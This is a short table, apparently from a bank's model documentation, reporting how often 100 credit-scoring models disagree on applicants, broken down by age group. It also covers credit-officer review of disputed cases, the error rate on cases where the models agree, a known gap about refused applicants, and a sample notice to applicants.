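| Measures | Average pairwise disagreement, and a conflict ratio for each applicant, at the decision threshold in use |
| Overall result | 4.6% average pairwise disagreement (95% interval 4.2–5.0%, from resampling both models and applicants). All 100 models agreed on 80% of applicants. |
| Results by group | Under 40: 4.0% (3.6–4.4%). Aged 40 and over: 5.5% (4.9–6.1%). |
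| Disputed cases | A credit officer reviews every applicant with a conflict ratio above 0.10. This covers 510 of 6,000 applicants under 40 (8.5%) and 490 of 4,000 older applicants (12.3%). |
| Agreed cases | The bank checked a random sample of 400 past borrowers on whom all the models agreed. The models were wrong about 16 of them, or 4% (2.5–6.4%). |
| Known gap | The bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. |
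| Notice to a disputed applicant | "Of 100 comparable models, 70 would have approved your application and 30 would have refused it. A credit officer made the final decision." |
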